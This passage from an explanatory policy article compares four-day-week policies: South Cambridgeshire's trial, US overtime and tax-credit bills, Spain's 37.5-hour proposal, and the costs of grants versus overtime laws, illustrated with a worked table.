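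South Cambridgeshire District Council, in the east of England, went further than Iceland. In January 2023 it began offering desk-based staff a 32-hour week at full pay if they did all their work, and it later extended the offer to refuse collectors. The council tracked 24 service measures, such as how quickly it answered calls and decided planning applications. In 2025 researchers from the universities of Salford, Bradford and Cambridge found that 21 had improved or stayed about the same and three, all in housing, had got worse. The council was also saving nearly £400,000 a year, mostly because it could fill permanent posts it had been covering with expensive agency staff.

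In 2023, soon after the shorter week began, the Conservative government asked the council to end it, arguing that the council shouldn't give up as much as a fifth of its capacity. The government then issued a formal notice requiring detailed performance data. The Labour government let the notice lapse, and in July 2025 the council voted to make the shorter week permanent. Later that year Labour's local government secretary, Steve Reed, also criticised the shorter week, citing the housing results.

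Supporters and opponents of the four-day week could both cite the South Cambridgeshire study. OpenAI's clause requires a team to hold service levels constant, but with 24 measures, a few will nearly always decline, even without a shorter week. Anyone who runs a pilot needs to decide beforehand how many may decline, and by how much. Faster planning decisions may not matter to a tenant waiting for a repair. The savings on agency staff also depend on other councils not offering a four-day week. South Cambridgeshire attracts applicants partly because its offer is unusual, and it would lose some of that advantage if every council did the same.

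### Bills in the United States

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act in March 2024. American employers have to pay most hourly workers one and a half times their normal rate after 40 hours in a week, and the bill would have lowered this threshold to 32 hours over four years. It would also have required the higher rate after eight hours in a day and double pay after 12. Employers could not have cut weekly pay to make up for the change. The bill included no money for employers, and it expired at the end of that Congress without a vote.

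California legislators had proposed something similar in 2022, for companies with more than 500 employees. The state's Chamber of Commerce called it a "job killer", and the bill didn't get out of committee.

Bills in Maryland and Massachusetts proposed tax credits instead. Maryland's, introduced in 2023, would have created a pilot for employers with at least 30 staff that cut some employees' weeks from 40 hours to 32 without reducing their pay. It would have limited the credits to $750,000 a year statewide. If the credits had to cover all the pay for the eight hours cut each week, that would have been enough for 72 employees earning $25 an hour, at $10,400 each. The sponsors withdrew the bill within months. The Massachusetts bill, also from 2023, proposed a two-year pilot and didn't become law either.

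A tax credit is simpler to run than Poland's grants because the tax authority already deals with every firm. But a charity, school or start-up that makes no profit gains nothing from a credit unless the government pays out any amount above its tax bill. Non-profits and small companies were common in the privately organised trials, so a credit without such payments would miss many of the employers most willing to take part.

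### A grant compared with an overtime law

For the employee earning $1,000 for a 40-hour week, a 32-hour overtime threshold with weekly pay protected raises the hourly rate from $25 to $31.25. Each hour beyond 32 then costs the employer one and a half times that, or about $46.88. A grant could instead pay the employer $25 for each of the eight hours cut from the week.

| | Hours worked | Employer pays per week | Government pays per week |
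| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 40 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Grant for the missing hours | 32 | $800 | $200 |
| Overtime law, employee goes home | 32 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Overtime law, employee stays | 40 | $1,375 | $0 |

For a company with 100 such employees, the grant costs the government $1.04 million a year. The law costs the government almost nothing, but if everyone keeps working 40 hours, the company's wage bill rises by $1.95 million a year. Employees would then earn more but work as many hours as before. This is the main risk of using an overtime law to give people more free time, because the law makes the fifth day expensive but doesn't forbid it.

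How much the law would cost companies depends on how much time AI saves. If AI saves eight hours a week, the employee can finish the week's work in 32 hours, and the company doesn't need to pay for eight more. If AI saves no time, the company has to pay the employee $375 in overtime for those eight hours or hire someone else to work them for $250, at $31.25 an hour. The law would therefore push companies towards hiring. It would work best where suitable people are looking for jobs and worst where employers already can't fill their vacancies.

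The grant has the opposite problem. A company in which AI saves all eight hours gets $200 a week for work it would have gotten anyway. The government could reduce the grant as AI saves more time, but only the company knows how much time it saves, so every applicant would have a reason to underreport it. Paying every company the same amount is easier, but the companies with the most to gain from AI will be the first to apply.

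Pay protection also matters, because without it a company could set a job's hourly rate at $22.73. Thirty-two hours at that rate and eight at one and a half times it come to $1,000, so the employee would work 40 hours for the same weekly pay as before. A ban on cutting current pay prevents this for existing staff, but companies might still be able to hire new employees at the lower rate.

Overtime laws and grants would also help different people. An overtime law would help an hourly warehouse worker who saves little time with AI, but not salaried staff who aren't entitled to overtime pay. Those staff include many of the managers and professionals who say AI saves them the most time. Grants, to judge by Poland, go mainly to offices. A government that wanted shorter hours for both groups would probably need both policies, or a legal limit on hours that also covers salaried workers.

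### Unions, employers and economists

In the United States, the AFL-CIO, the main union federation, endorsed Sanders's overtime bill, and Shawn Fain, president of the car workers' union, spoke for it at a Senate hearing. Fain's union had demanded a 32-hour week for 40 hours' pay during its 2023 strike but settled without it. Juliet Schor, one of the researchers behind the six-country study, also testified for the bill. Bill Cassidy, the senior Republican on the committee, argued that small businesses already short of staff couldn't afford it.

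Spain's government proposed a law to lower the standard week from 40 hours to 37.5, and in late talks offered €350 million to €375 million in direct aid to firms in sectors including shops, hospitality, hairdressing, cleaning and farming. Crónica Económica reports that about 470,000 firms would share the money, with a limit of €6,000 each. If all of them applied, they would receive less than €800 each on average.

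A hair salon with five employees, each paid €20,000 a year, would lose hours worth €6,250 a year. The maximum payment would cover almost all of that loss in the first year, but the average payment only about six or seven weeks of it. The aid was meant for productivity and digital tools, so perhaps the government hoped it would pay for itself. Software seems unlikely to help someone cut hair faster, although online booking might save a few phone calls.

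The offer didn't persuade employers' groups, which wanted to settle hours through collective agreements. After ten months of talks, union representatives accused the groups of blocking a deal. The employers' argument is reasonable, since an agreement for one industry can take account of how much time that industry saves. But such an agreement only shortens hours if unions are strong enough to secure the reduction.

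In a survey by Cepyme, which represents small and medium-sized Spanish firms, 90% of respondents expected the 37.5-hour week to have a negative effect, according to El Cronista. About 52% foresaw "extreme" measures. El Cronista reported in its headline that half of firms might dismiss staff, but the measures also included abandoning projects. The firms were answering an employers' group about a law they opposed, so they had reason to exaggerate the harm. Still, they were predicting it from a cut of only two and a half hours a week, less than a third of the cut OpenAI suggests. Spain's Congress rejected the bill in September 2025.

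Economists object mostly to the cost. Euronews (2025) cites warnings that Poland's plans could raise firms' operating costs, make them less competitive and slow growth. Żurawski blames France's 35-hour week for higher labour costs and for the state's need to borrow €310 billion. Shorter hours may well have raised labour costs, but a budget deficit more than two decades later has many other causes, and Żurawski does not estimate how much of it comes from working time.

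The best economic case for a grant is that other employers can learn from the results. An insurer that tries a four-day week bears all the risk, while its rivals can copy whatever works. Too few firms will therefore experiment unless somebody shares the cost. This is a good reason to pay for trials that produce useful evidence, but not to pay for shorter hours indefinitely. A government that gives an employer 500,000 zloty could at least ask it to publish its output before and after the trial. It could also choose recipients by lottery from the eligible applicants and use the rest as a fair comparison group. Poland had nearly 2,000 applicants and could have done both.
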